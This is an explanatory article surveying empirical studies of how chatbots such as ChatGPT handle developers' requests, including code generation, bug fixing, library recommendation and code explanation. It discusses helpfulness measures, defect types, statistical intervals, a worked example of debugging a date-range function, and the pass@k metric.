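# How chatbots perform on different software engineering tasks

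## What developers ask chatbots and how the answers are judged

Chatbots are general-purpose language models that people use through conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Software developers ask them to write programs, fix bugs, suggest libraries, explain code and answer technical questions. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, found that 90% of professional developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026.

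*What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025), a study of 686 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, found that ChatGPT was more helpful for generating code than for explaining it. ChatGPT may be worse at explaining code than at writing it. Developers who wanted an explanation may also have shown it too little of the project, and the usual ways of scoring answers may suit code better than prose.

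### The main types of request

Code generation means writing new code from a description. A typical prompt is "Write a Python function that merges overlapping date ranges", and the answer is a block of code with a few sentences around it. Developers often supply code of their own. For *An Empirical Study on Developers' Shared Conversations with ChatGPT* (2024), Hao, Hasan and colleagues sorted by hand the opening prompts of 580 conversations that developers had posted on GitHub. Of the code generation requests, 48% contained only a description in words. Another 24% asked for changes to an existing implementation, 12% included surrounding code that the new code had to fit, and 11% asked for a translation into another programming language or platform. The remaining 5% asked for tests.

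A developer who asks for a bug fix might write, "This function crashes with an IndexError when the list is empty. What is wrong?" The answer may be a diagnosis, a patch (a proposed change to existing code) or both. In 36% of the requests for help with a fault that Hao and colleagues examined, the developer's input was an error message, a warning or a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the crash. Only 19% combined code with the error or a description of the misbehavior, and 16% described the misbehavior without any code.

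In library and API recommendation, a developer asks which of other people's code to use, as in "Which JavaScript library should I use to format dates?" A library is a reusable package of code, and its API is the set of functions through which a program uses it. Developers often ask the chatbot to write code in the same request. Hao and colleagues describe a code reviewer who wanted a colleague to use the date library Day.js. The reviewer asked ChatGPT how to reproduce an existing line of code with Day.js and posted the conversation, and the colleague implemented the suggestion.

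Developers ask for code explanation when they already have the code and want to know what it does, how it works or why someone wrote it that way. Many of these prompts begin "Explain this code", followed by the code. Others are narrower, such as "what is calling combinedUrlActions?", which *Programming by Chat* (2026) quotes in its analysis of 11,579 sessions where developers used an AI assistant inside their code editor. Nobody could answer that question from the function alone, because the code that calls it is elsewhere in the project.

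Information seeking covers facts, concepts and practices in software engineering. One developer in the GitHub conversations asked how much memory WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, can use in Chrome. Another asked "How to make an iOS framework M1 compatible?" Answers to how-to questions like the second give steps that may well include code, so information seeking can overlap with code generation.

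### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and appends it to the text. The probability of an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is the product of the terms P(*y*ₜ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), where *c* is the context, meaning all the input the model has when it answers. Many current models first generate intermediate reasoning in the same way, and later tokens depend on that reasoning too.

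The probabilities come from numerical weights that the developer of the model set during training, on very large amounts of text and code. These weights do not change while the model answers. They carry general knowledge, such as the syntax of Python or the usual way to call a popular library, up to the training cutoff, the date after which the model has seen no training data. Knowledge of a particular project has to come in through *c*. (A well-known open-source project may have been in the training data, though perhaps in a version that is years old.)

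If the context lacks the function that a question is about, the model still produces fluent text. That text can contain a hallucination, which is an invented function, package or fact presented as real, or it can give an answer that would suit most projects but fails in this one. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) surveyed 131 software professionals and found that limited awareness of context was among their most frequent complaints. Some respondents said they had to repeat instructions the model had already received.

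### Three settings

In plain chat, the model works from what the developer types or pastes, which is often chosen hastily. About two thirds of the GitHub conversations in Hao and colleagues' data consisted of a single prompt and a single reply, so the developer never added anything missing from the first message. Developers supplied an issue report in 13% of the requests for help with a fault, often as a link they expected ChatGPT to open. A chatbot without web access receives only the URL, not the report.

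In chat with web search, the model first writes a query, a search program runs it, and the text of the pages it finds goes into the context. This helps with anything newer than the training cutoff, such as a library function renamed last month, and it lets the answer cite a page that the developer can open. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the yearly questionnaire of a question-and-answer site for programmers, 93% of those who answered a question about source attribution called it at least somewhat important. Web search doesn't give the model access to a company's private code, and a page about the wrong version of a library can make an answer worse.

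A coding agent is the same kind of model with tools to read files, run commands and edit code by itself. The model writes an instruction such as "open this file", a program runs it and adds the output to the context, and this repeats until the model stops giving instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with such agents, found that the agents usually read and search files before changing anything. More than 45% of their tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and version history. An agent can also run the project's tests and respond to a failure before the developer sees any answer. However, it still sees only the files it has opened, not the whole codebase.

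Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 63% of AI users in the autumn survey still used chatbots, while 66% used coding agents. Whether developers used a chatbot or an agent matters when interpreting older research, because a study of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 mostly measured what a model could do with the text a developer chose to paste.

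### Ways of judging an answer

The most direct way to check code is to run it. A test suite is a set of programs that run the code and check whether it behaves as required. For the date-range function above, one test might give the function January 1–5 and January 4–9 and check that it returns January 1–9. Most coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, use test suites. Once the tests are written, they are easy to repeat, and the results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

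Tests check only the behavior they cover. A function can pass every test and still fail on an input that no one thought of, contain a security hole, or be so tangled that the next developer has to rewrite it. Tests can also reject a correct solution if they require a detail that the prompt never mentioned. Explanations can't be tested this way because they can't be executed. Tests can confirm that a recommended library installs and runs, but not that it was a sensible choice.

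A prose answer needs a grader, who may compare it with a reference answer written by an expert or mark it against a rubric, a list of facts or qualities that the answer must contain, each marked separately. A rubric for explaining the date-range function could require the answer to say that the function sorts the ranges, then merges those that overlap, and that it treats two ranges sharing a single day as overlapping. An answer that includes the first two facts but misses the last would lose a third of the marks, whereas a grader going by overall impression might well accept it.

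This kind of marking can catch omissions and false statements in text, including explanations of why code looks the way it does. However, it misses false claims that no item on the list covers, and it gives no credit for true and useful remarks outside the list. Graders also disagree with each other. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When two members of Hao and colleagues' team independently sorted 100 prompts by type of request, kappa was 0.77, which counts as substantial agreement, though they still disagreed on some prompts. Judging whether an explanation is correct is probably harder than classifying a request.

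Because human graders are slow and expensive, many researchers use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It can grade thousands of answers against the same rubric. But if the judge has not seen the code, it has little besides the rubric to help it catch plausible but false claims.

Another approach looks for signs of whether the answer helped the user, such as thanks, complaints, use of the code or a closed issue, rather than judging the answer's text. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) examined 1,152 conversations linked from GitHub issues (threads in which people report bugs or request features) and used the sentiment of the text to assess developers' satisfaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It uses a language model to label users' messages for sentiment and specific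 complaints, such as misunderstood requests or unrequested features, and predicts satisfaction from those labels.

This kind of evidence can show whether an answer met the person's actual need, which no test or rubric captures, but it is noisy. Few people write down their displeasure. Messages containing only negative feedback, such as "The same error persists", made up 6% of prompts in the longer conversations from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) and 2% in those from issues. Silence may mean that the answer worked or that the developer gave up. Searching the finished project for the chatbot's code can also miss answers that helped. In a survey by Santos and colleagues, 83% of professionals said they use generated code as a reference and modify it, while 36% said they paste it in directly. A helpful explanation may leave no trace in the project at all.

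Users can also be satisfied with a wrong answer if they don't realize it is wrong. Many are aware of this risk. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and under 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

### How often each type of request occurs

Hao and colleagues drew their 580 conversations from DevGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT links that developers posted between July and October 2023. They set aside 53 opening prompts that were unclear or unrelated to software and sorted the other 527 into 16 types. The table shows their counts for the six most common types and each type's share of the 527.

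| Type of request | Pull requests | Issues | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 40 | 90 | 25% |
| How-to instructions | 26 | 74 | 19% |
| Concepts and facts | 37 | 45 | 16% |
| Resolving a fault | 24 | 46 | 13% |
| Code review | 18 | 12 | 6% |
| Understanding code | 13 | 10 | 4% |
| Ten other types | 40 | 52 | 17% |

Code generation is the most common request, but the two information-seeking rows, how-to instructions and concepts, together make up 35%. Requests to explain code are rare, with only 23 prompts, and over half of them come from pull requests, where a reviewer has to understand someone else's change. Library recommendation has no row because the taxonomy doesn't treat it as a separate type. Chatbots also seem to return code more often than developers explicitly ask for it. In the larger collection behind *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*,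 76% of conversations contained code written by ChatGPT.

These conversations are in English, use chatbots that are now three years old, and were all ones that somebody thought worth showing to colleagues. In the coding agent sessions that *SWE-chat* covers, the most common specific request was to understand existing code or behavior (18.2% of prompts), followed by operations on the version history (12.6%), new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%). Another 31.5% fell into a broad "other" category. The 18% is not directly comparable with the 4% that Hao and colleagues found, because *SWE-chat* counts every prompt in a session and they counted only the first. Still, developers don't have to paste in code before asking a question when their agent can open the files, and that alone could make such questions more frequent.

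Most questions that developers ask chatbots may not be about code in the narrow sense. In the sessions that *Programming by Chat* analyzed, developers asked mainly about behavior, outputs and feature logic, and relatively rarely about what a specific piece of code does. When something broke, they described the symptoms, pasted machine output, and left the assistant to find the cause.

Surveys count people instead of requests, so their figures are much higher. Of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it for deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a training company's summary of the same survey, gives figures two to three points higher for code generation and debugging. It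 also reports that 59.4% use AI for straightforward technical questions, 58.1% for writing or improving tests and 49.7% for understanding a new codebase. So about half of these developers use AI to understand unfamiliar code, even if they ask for new code more often.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they are not a random sample. It also notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its basic question about AI use to include agents, so part of any change since 2025 may come from the wording.

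## What 686 developer conversations with ChatGPT showed

In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) studied which conversations with ChatGPT helped developers resolve issues on GitHub. This preprint describes the method in detail. The journal version, *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, appeared in *Empirical Software Engineering* in November 2025. By the researchers' measure, 428 of 686 conversations helped (62%). Code generation helped in 123 of 196 cases and code explanation in only 11 of 26. How much that difference means depends on how they sorted the conversations and what they counted as help.

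### How the researchers collected and sorted the conversations

In May 2023, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users share conversations through public links, and developers started pasting these links into GitHub issues. Ehsani and colleagues collected every public link they found in issues from January 2023 to April 2024, which gave them 876 conversations from 823 issues in 655 projects. They excluded 190 that had nothing to do with resolving the issue, such as a link posted only to report that it didn't open. The remaining 686 came from 543 projects.

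Two of the researchers sorted the conversations by task, giving each one or two of nine labels. To work out what terse prompts were for, they also read the issue thread up to the point where someone brought in ChatGPT. They developed the labels on 300 threads, reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.89, and then divided the remaining conversations between them.

Code generation (196 conversations) includes requests such as "Create a bash script to perform server shutdown procedures". Library, API and tool recommendation (182) also includes questions about using a library that the project already has. For example, one developer asked why a React component became paler while the user was dragging a list, which another reader might have classified as a bug. Bug fixing has 120 conversations, and information seeking has 111, including one that began "What is Hacker News". Code enhancement (77) means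 adding functions to code that the developer supplies. System design (33) covers questions such as how to add an integration environment to a project that already has three other environments. Test generation (5) and comment writing (4) are rare.

Code explanation has only 26 conversations, partly because the label is narrow. It applies when a developer asks for an explanation of code that is in the conversation. For example, one developer who had never used HTML canvas, a way of drawing on web pages, pasted in code that used it and asked for an explanation. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* uses a wider label, "understanding", which also covers clarifying the issue itself. It fitted 15% of a sample of 289 conversations, compared with 4% for code explanation here.

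The nine counts add up to 754, so 68 conversations have two labels. If a developer asked ChatGPT to explain a function and then to rewrite it, one "helpful" verdict counts under both tasks. The rates for different tasks are therefore not fully independent.

### What counted as helpful

The researchers judged whether ChatGPT had helped by looking for signs in the issue threads and in the projects' later history, without asking the developers. They had drawn up their list of signs after reading 100 random threads.

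The most common sign, found in 144 conversations, was that a later commit (a saved change to the code) or pull request used the code or idea ChatGPT had suggested. In 112 conversations, developers used the answer to generate ideas, and in 71 they used it to identify problems or plan work. Developers explicitly praised the answer in 102 cases and reacted to the link with an approving emoji in 37. One conversation could show several signs, so these figures add up to more than 428.

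Another 103 conversations contained code from ChatGPT but showed none of these signs. For 87 of them, Ehsani and colleagues searched the commits made after the link appeared for ChatGPT's code, using NiCad, which detects copied code even after small edits such as renamed variables. They found only two matches, with similarities of 88% and 100%. They labeled the other 101 conversations unhelpful, including 16 they did not check because NiCad could not read their code, which was in languages such as TypeScript.

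The low number of matches doesn't prove that the code was useless. A developer may have understood the approach and written a different version, which NiCad would miss.

A conversation counted as helpful only if someone visibly valued or used ChatGPT's answer. If nobody praised the answer and no related change followed, the conversation counted as unhelpful, even if the person who asked had learned what they needed. The measure can also overstate helpfulness. An approving emoji doesn't establish that an answer was correct, and the researchers acknowledge that people sometimes express thanks for answers that didn't help.

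### Helpful rates by task

The table gives the share of helpful conversations for each task, with a 95% interval for the rate that a much larger sample of the same kind might show. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. For a share *p* of *n* conversations, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

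| Task | Conversations | Helpful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 33 | 94% | 80–98% |
| Bug fixing | 120 | 66% | 57–74% |
| Code generation | 196 | 63% | 56–69% |
| Library, API and tool recommendation | 182 | 57% | 50–64% |
| Code explanation | 26 | 42% | 26–61% |
| Information seeking | 111 | at least half | |
| Code enhancement | 77 | at least half | |
| All conversations | 686 | 62% | 59–66% |

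The preprint gives the code generation rate as 62%, but 123 of 196 is 62.8%. ChatGPT must have been helpful in at least half of the conversations for both information seeking and code enhancement, because code explanation was the only task with more unhelpful than helpful conversations. The five tasks with exact rates account for at most about 210 of the 258 unhelpful conversations, so even if every test and comment request failed, ChatGPT was helpful in no more than about 79% of the information seeking and code enhancement conversations combined.

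Ehsani and colleagues rank the tasks differently, describing ChatGPT as most effective at code generation, followed by library recommendation and then bug fixing. This order matches the number of helpful conversations (123, about 104 and about 79), which mostly reflects how often developers made each kind of request. By the share of conversations that were helpful, bug fixing is slightly ahead of code generation, and library recommendation is below the overall average.

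System design has by far the highest rate of helpful conversations, with 31 out of 33. Most of these developers wanted to brainstorm or hear about common practices, and they often gave enough general background for that. The standard may also have been easier to meet, since a bug fix has to work but a list of options can help a discussion even if nobody adopts any of them.

The rate for code explanation is much less certain. If the researchers had judged two of the 26 conversations differently, it would have been 50%. The interval runs from 26% to 61% and overlaps with the one for code generation, though this doesn't rule out a real difference. The difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 38 points. A standard chi-square test gives *p* = 0.045, and the version corrected for small samples gives 0.07. Explanation also stands out partly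 because it had the lowest rate of several tasks, and the lowest of several noisy rates tends to be an underestimate.

So the sample gives moderate evidence that explanation went worse than code generation, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 15-point difference between explanation and library recommendation is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.15).

### What developers said was wrong

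For the 258 unhelpful conversations, the researchers looked for comments in the issue threads that said what was wrong with the answer. They sorted the defects into five types, with a kappa of 0.87:

- **Incorrect** (54 conversations): the answer was factually wrong or the code failed. One developer tried a regular expression from ChatGPT, a pattern for matching text, and it didn't work.
- **Incomplete** (39): the answer left out too much to be useful. A typical comment was "not too bad, but also still very generic".
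- **Irrelevant** (19): the answer was outdated or did not fit the issue. One reply described an unrelated way for users to log in.
- **Unclear** (14): the answer was vague or confusing. In a discussion of a new feature, a developer complained of "absolute vagueries about the specifics".
- **Hallucinated** (11): one developer looked for a library feature that ChatGPT had suggested and found no trace of it in the source code or documentation.

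The other 121 conversations, almost half of the unhelpful ones, had no stated defect. Their issues were unresolved, and the threads didn't show whether the answer was wrong, the developer had lost interest or the project had moved on.

The next table divides the defects by task. The last column shows how often developers reported a defect, as a share of all conversations for that task. Conversations with two labels appear in two rows, so the rows add up to 147 defects rather than 137.

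| Task | Incorrect | Incomplete | Unclear | Irrelevant | Hallucinated | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 of 26 | 38% |
| Library, API and tool recommendation | 23 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 49 of 182 | 27% |
| Information seeking | 0 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 28 of 111 | 25% |
| Bug fixing | 13 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 21 of 120 | 18% |
| Code enhancement | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 77 | 16% |
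| Code generation | 12 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 26 of 196 | 13% |
| System design | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 33 | 3% |

Code explanation had the highest defect rate, although library recommendation had the most defects in total, as Ehsani and colleagues point out. The 95% interval is 22–57% for explanation and 9–19% for code generation, so the two tasks differ more clearly in defect rate than in helpful rate. Half of the defects in explanations were omissions. The researchers saw many cases where a developer had pasted code without enough information about the rest of the codebase or the issue.

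Developers did not label any information-seeking answer incorrect. Fifteen of the 28 defects were omissions, and only the four hallucinations were plainly false. The researchers still advise against using ChatGPT as a search engine for resolving issues, because factual errors are hard to notice. The developers who asked about WebAssembly's memory use in Chrome doubted the answer only because other sources contradicted it. If nobody had looked at those sources, the answer might have been counted as a success. A low count of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that these answers were accurate.

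Errors in code are easier to spot because developers usually run it. That probably explains why "incorrect" is the most common complaint about bug fixes and generated code, and why it is so common for library questions, where a call to the wrong function fails immediately.

### Prompts, projects and issues

The researchers also compared helpful and unhelpful conversations on dozens of measurements. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks and so reduces the influence of a few enormous prompts. Of the 17 conversational measurements that first looked significant, 11 remained so after the researchers corrected for the false positives that come from testing many measurements. For some of the measurements, the table shows the average for unhelpful conversations divided by the average for helpful ones.

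| Measurement | Unhelpful compared with helpful | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the developer's prompts | 1.42 times | yes |
| Average size of pasted code | 1.13 times | yes |
| Number of pasted code snippets | 0.89 times | yes |
| Mentions of APIs in prompts | 1.39 times | yes |
| Polite words in prompts | 0.27 times | yes |
| Lines of code in the project | 0.28 times | yes |
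| Stars (users who bookmarked the project) | 0.73 times | no |
| Developer's GitHub activity in the past year | 0.95 times | no |
| Developers in the issue thread | 1.11 times | yes |
| Size of the resulting patch | 0.30 times | yes |

Developers in helpful conversations wrote fewer words and pasted more but smaller pieces of code than those in unhelpful ones. Both groups of conversations had a median of two prompts, and 93% of each group had no more than ten.

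Unhelpful conversations also changed topic more abruptly, as measured by a statistical model of the topics in neighboring exchanges. In one, a developer asked about an error in PyScript, a tool for running Python in web pages, and then immediately asked how to put Python code in a website. Misunderstandings had a similar effect. A developer who asked for a "load generator in go" had to explain after the first answer that they meant CPU load.

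Some of the study's summaries overstate these results. The study reports that popular projects and experienced developers benefit more from ChatGPT, but the difference in stars was not significant, and the difference in developers' activity was no longer significant after the correction. The evidence for a difference by project size is stronger.

The study also describes the prompts in helpful conversations as more readable, but the only significant readability result was their higher SMOG grade. SMOG estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher grade means harder text. The groups barely differed on the other readability score, Flesch Reading Ease.

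The researchers grouped the issues by their wording and had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest names for the groups, which they checked by hand. Compatibility and compilation errors had the highest helpful rate at 67%, followed by feature requests for APIs and libraries (65%), installation and configuration (64%), debugging and testing (60%), and performance and refactoring (55%). Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. Chance could easily produce a spread of this size, since a chi-square test across the five groups gives *p* of about 0.4. It is still plausible that ChatGPT does better on narrow technical problems than on ones that need knowledge of a project's internals.

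Few of these correlations show what caused a conversation to succeed. When an answer fails, the developer has to describe the problem again, paste the new error and object to the last suggestion, which makes the prompts longer. The researchers noticed that API mentions were also more frequent in unhelpful conversations, because developers were referring back to ChatGPT's mistakes. Rudeness may also be a result of failure, as when one developer wrote "the zip file name is wrong dimwit" after ChatGPT got the name wrong.

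The link between helpfulness and larger patches comes partly from how helpfulness was measured. Direct implementation counted as a sign of helpfulness, and more than half of the issues had a patch size of zero, so helpful conversations were bound to have larger patches on average. Difficulty could also explain several of the correlations, since a hard problem tends to produce long prompts, long discussions and poor answers regardless of how the developer writes.

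### Missing information in prompts

An earlier study, *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025), looked more closely at what developers left out of their prompts. The researchers read 433 conversations from the issues in DevGPT and marked each prompt for four kinds of gap: missing context, such as the developer's goal or the error log; missing specifications, such as the programming language; unclear instructions; and several problems mixed together. They counted a conversation as effective if its issue was closed.

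Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025) found gaps in 334 of 749 prompts from open issues (44.6%) and in 107 of 849 from closed ones (12.6%). In the paper's conference abstract, they give 54.7% and 13.2% instead. The later study of 686 conversations repeats the 54.7% figure as "over 54% of prompts", but that figure applies only to open issues. By the full paper's counts, 28% of all 1,598 prompts had gaps.

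Missing context was by far the most common gap, with 262 cases in open issues and 77 in closed ones. One developer asked how to make a Python library "suspend-aware", so that it would cope with the computer going to sleep, but didn't describe the library or the framework beneath it. ChatGPT's answer used functions that did not exist. Another developer, who wanted to merge rows from several database tables, got a poor first answer, then added the structure of the tables and got working help on the next attempt.

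That second case is what one would expect if missing context causes bad answers, and the totals are also consistent with that explanation. Among conversations that lacked context at some stage, 25 of 56 in closed issues ended with no gaps, compared with 17 of 89 in open issues. But an issue can be open because it is difficult, the maintainers are busy or nobody cares about it any more, and it can be closed without help from ChatGPT. A developer who supplies missing details may also work harder on the issue in other ways.

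The people marking the gaps could usually see whether the issue was open or closed, which might have influenced them. To check, they marked 50 conversations again with the issue status hidden. They found additional gaps in only four, three of which came from closed issues, so any bias was probably small.

The researchers then used features of the prompts, such as misspellings, readability, and the number and size of code snippets, to predict whether an issue was closed. Their best model was right 62% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing "closed", which would have been right 61% of the time because 262 of the 433 conversations came from closed issues. The first prompt, which a developer writes before anything has gone wrong, was almost the same length in both groups, with a median of 41 words in open issues and 40 in closed ones. This supports the idea that the extra words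 in unhelpful conversations came mostly after a failure.

Neither study gave ChatGPT the same question with and without the missing information. Doing so would show how much context matters and remove differences in difficulty and effort between developers.

### Does the measure favor code?

Because a commit can show that code helped but not that an explanation did, code generation has an additional way to count as helpful.

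An explanation could still receive praise or an emoji, or help someone plan a change. Direct implementation appeared in only 144 of the 428 helpful conversations, so at least 284 showed some other sign of being helpful. Explanations can also contribute to code that a project accepts. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (Silva, Dantas and Maia, 2025) examined 155 conversations linked from 139 merged pull requests, which are changes that have become part of a project, and found 14 types of request, including requests for technical explanations.

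The reported defects allow a rough check on how large the bias could be. Of the 15 unhelpful explanations, 10 had a stated defect, so they were not counted as unhelpful just because they lacked commits. The other five had no stated defect, and neither did 47 of the 73 unhelpful code generation conversations. If all 52 of these conversations had actually helped, the rates would rise to 62% for explanation and 87% for code generation, and the difference would be slightly larger than before.

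The difference disappears only if the silent cases mean different things for explanation and code generation. If all five silent explanations helped and none of the silent code did, explanation would be at 62% and code generation at 63%. That assumption is extreme but not absurd, because the researchers searched later commits for unacknowledged code and had no equivalent search for unacknowledged explanations. With only five silent explanations, we can't tell from these data how much of the difference comes from how helpfulness was measured.

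Measuring sentiment instead of helpfulness in similar conversations gives a different ranking of tasks. *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* found that only 8% of debugging conversations were positive, compared with 47% of those about refactoring. Requests for understanding also did badly. In the study by Ehsani and colleagues, however, ChatGPT's rate of helpful conversations was among the highest for bug fixing and lowest for issues about performance and refactoring.

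Sentiment is a flawed measure of whether ChatGPT helped, because someone reporting a crash uses words like "error" and "fails" before ChatGPT has answered. The results also depend on the method. The model behind the 8% figure classified 78% of all conversations as negative. Ehsani and colleagues used a sentiment program made for software engineering, which could also classify text as neutral, and it classified similar shares of helpful (16%) and unhelpful (15%) conversations as negative.

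Counting reused code would give a much lower estimate of ChatGPT's value than either approach. Among the 360 issues with commits in *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, developers used ChatGPT's code in 46 (13%). They used it unchanged in fewer than half of those 46. About 70% of the reused code was ChatGPT's refactoring of code that developers had supplied. Judged by reuse alone, ChatGPT would seem best at improving existing code, and its explanations would not count.

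### Which conversations and which models

Developers chose which conversations to publish. A person who links to a conversation in an issue usually expects it to help, so Ehsani and colleagues were surprised that 38% did not. Developers probably didn't share conversations they had already found useless, or many that solved the problem immediately and needed no discussion.

Hao and colleagues found that 53% of the links in issues pointed to a possible solution, compared with 33% of those in pull requests. The sample therefore favors answers somebody could act on. Developers who only wanted to understand a piece of code had less reason to publish the conversation, so the 26 explanations may be unusual, perhaps involving more disputed or puzzling code than most.

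Issues also contain only a small part of the ChatGPT conversations shared on GitHub. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 conversations that developers had shared there between May 2023 and June 2024. Links in code files supplied 43% of them, commits 32% and issues only 12%. Of the 2,352 results that the search found in issues, 1,321 led to invalid links, in some cases because users had withdrawn the conversation. Nobody knows whether the missing conversations were better or worse than those that remained.

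The models are also old. The newest conversations in the study of 686 date from April 2024, more than two and a half years ago, and Li and colleagues found that sharing on GitHub peaked around August 2023. The conversations in DevGPT, which covers much of the same period, used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some of the failures reflect the limits of those models and of the chat product. ChatGPT did not recognize some links, recommended at least one abandoned library and seemed to handle large blocks of pasted code poorly.

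*Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) introduces a newer, larger set of 587,568 conversations from April 2023 to July 2025, with models from GPT-3.5 to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In 81% of them, the developer wrote one prompt and received one reply. Despite the collection's size, most of its conversations therefore have no follow-up message that could show whether the answer helped.

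Conversations that developers choose to share are also a poor way to compare models. In *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?*, developers reused code in 39 of 220 issues with GPT-3.5 conversations (18%) but in only 7 of 140 with GPT-4 conversations (5%). About 21% of conversations with each model were positive. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but developers may have given it harder problems or asked it for ideas more often than for code, and the counts don't adjust for this.

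## Writing new code

In the GitHub conversations, ChatGPT visibly helped developers who asked for new code 63% of the time. Developers could run the code, and a failed run often showed what to change.

### From description to working code

Suppose a developer asks for the Python function that merges overlapping date ranges, and the chatbot returns this draft:

```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
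    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function correctly sorts the ranges by start date and extends the previous range when the next one begins before it has ended. But when the developer runs it on January 1–5 and January 4–9, Python stops at the fifth line with the message "'tuple' object does not support item assignment". The draft stores each range as a tuple, a kind of list that a program cannot change after creating it. Because the message identifies the fault and the line, a model that has it in context can easily replace that line with `merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], end)`.

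The second draft correctly returns January 1–9 but still has a bug. It always uses the end date of the range that starts later, so given January 1–10 and January 3–4, it returns January 1–4 and loses six days. The bug produces no error message, so only someone who knows the right answer, or runs a test that contains it, will notice. The third draft uses whichever end date is later.

The function keeps January 1–5 and January 6–9 separate because they share no day. Neither running the code nor reading it can show whether this is correct, because the prompt didn't specify how to handle adjacent ranges. Joining them would probably suit a calendar of holidays but would not suit a list of hotel bookings.

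In plain chat, the developer has to run each draft and paste the error back, whereas a coding agent runs the code and reads the errors itself. *Developer-LLM Conversations* sampled 383 exchanges in which a syntax error (code that breaks the grammar of the language) was present in one reply and gone in the next. Between the two replies, the developer had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix in 23% of exchanges, asked a guiding question in 17%, and added specific instructions in 16%. Because the sample contains only successful repairs, it can't show which kind of prompt works best.

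### What a precise description and a test suite add

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, thinks models have become very good at following careful specifications, which reduce the number of programs that could count as correct. Its announcement of a coding benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), quotes an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model has to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The prompt lists the features the model can ignore, explains how to treat unusual labels such as 1 and True (which Python considers equal), and describes the two hidden checks. One compares the results with those of NetworkX 3.4.2, and the other requires the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster.

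A test suite turns such a description into something a program can check. Each failing test gives the model a concrete case to work on, and each passing test protects behavior that the next draft might break. (Companies that train models also use passing tests as a reward, which may be one reason why models are good at this kind of work.)

How much passing tests show about new code depends on who wrote them and when. Tests that existed before the request reflect what the project's developers wanted. If the model writes the tests along with the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass. A partial safeguard is to run the model's new tests on the old code. They should fail there because the feature doesn't exist yet, and any that pass aren't checking anything new.

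### Measuring success with pass@k

Researchers often report results for generated code as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* separately generated answers to a problem passes all its tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer passes.

Generating exactly *k* answers per problem and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues (2021), a team at OpenAI, described a better method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They generated a larger number of answers *n*, counted the *c* answers that passed, and calculated

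pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If fewer than *k* answers failed, no such group exists and the estimate is 1. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

If a model writes 10 answers to one problem and 3 pass, the pass@1 estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

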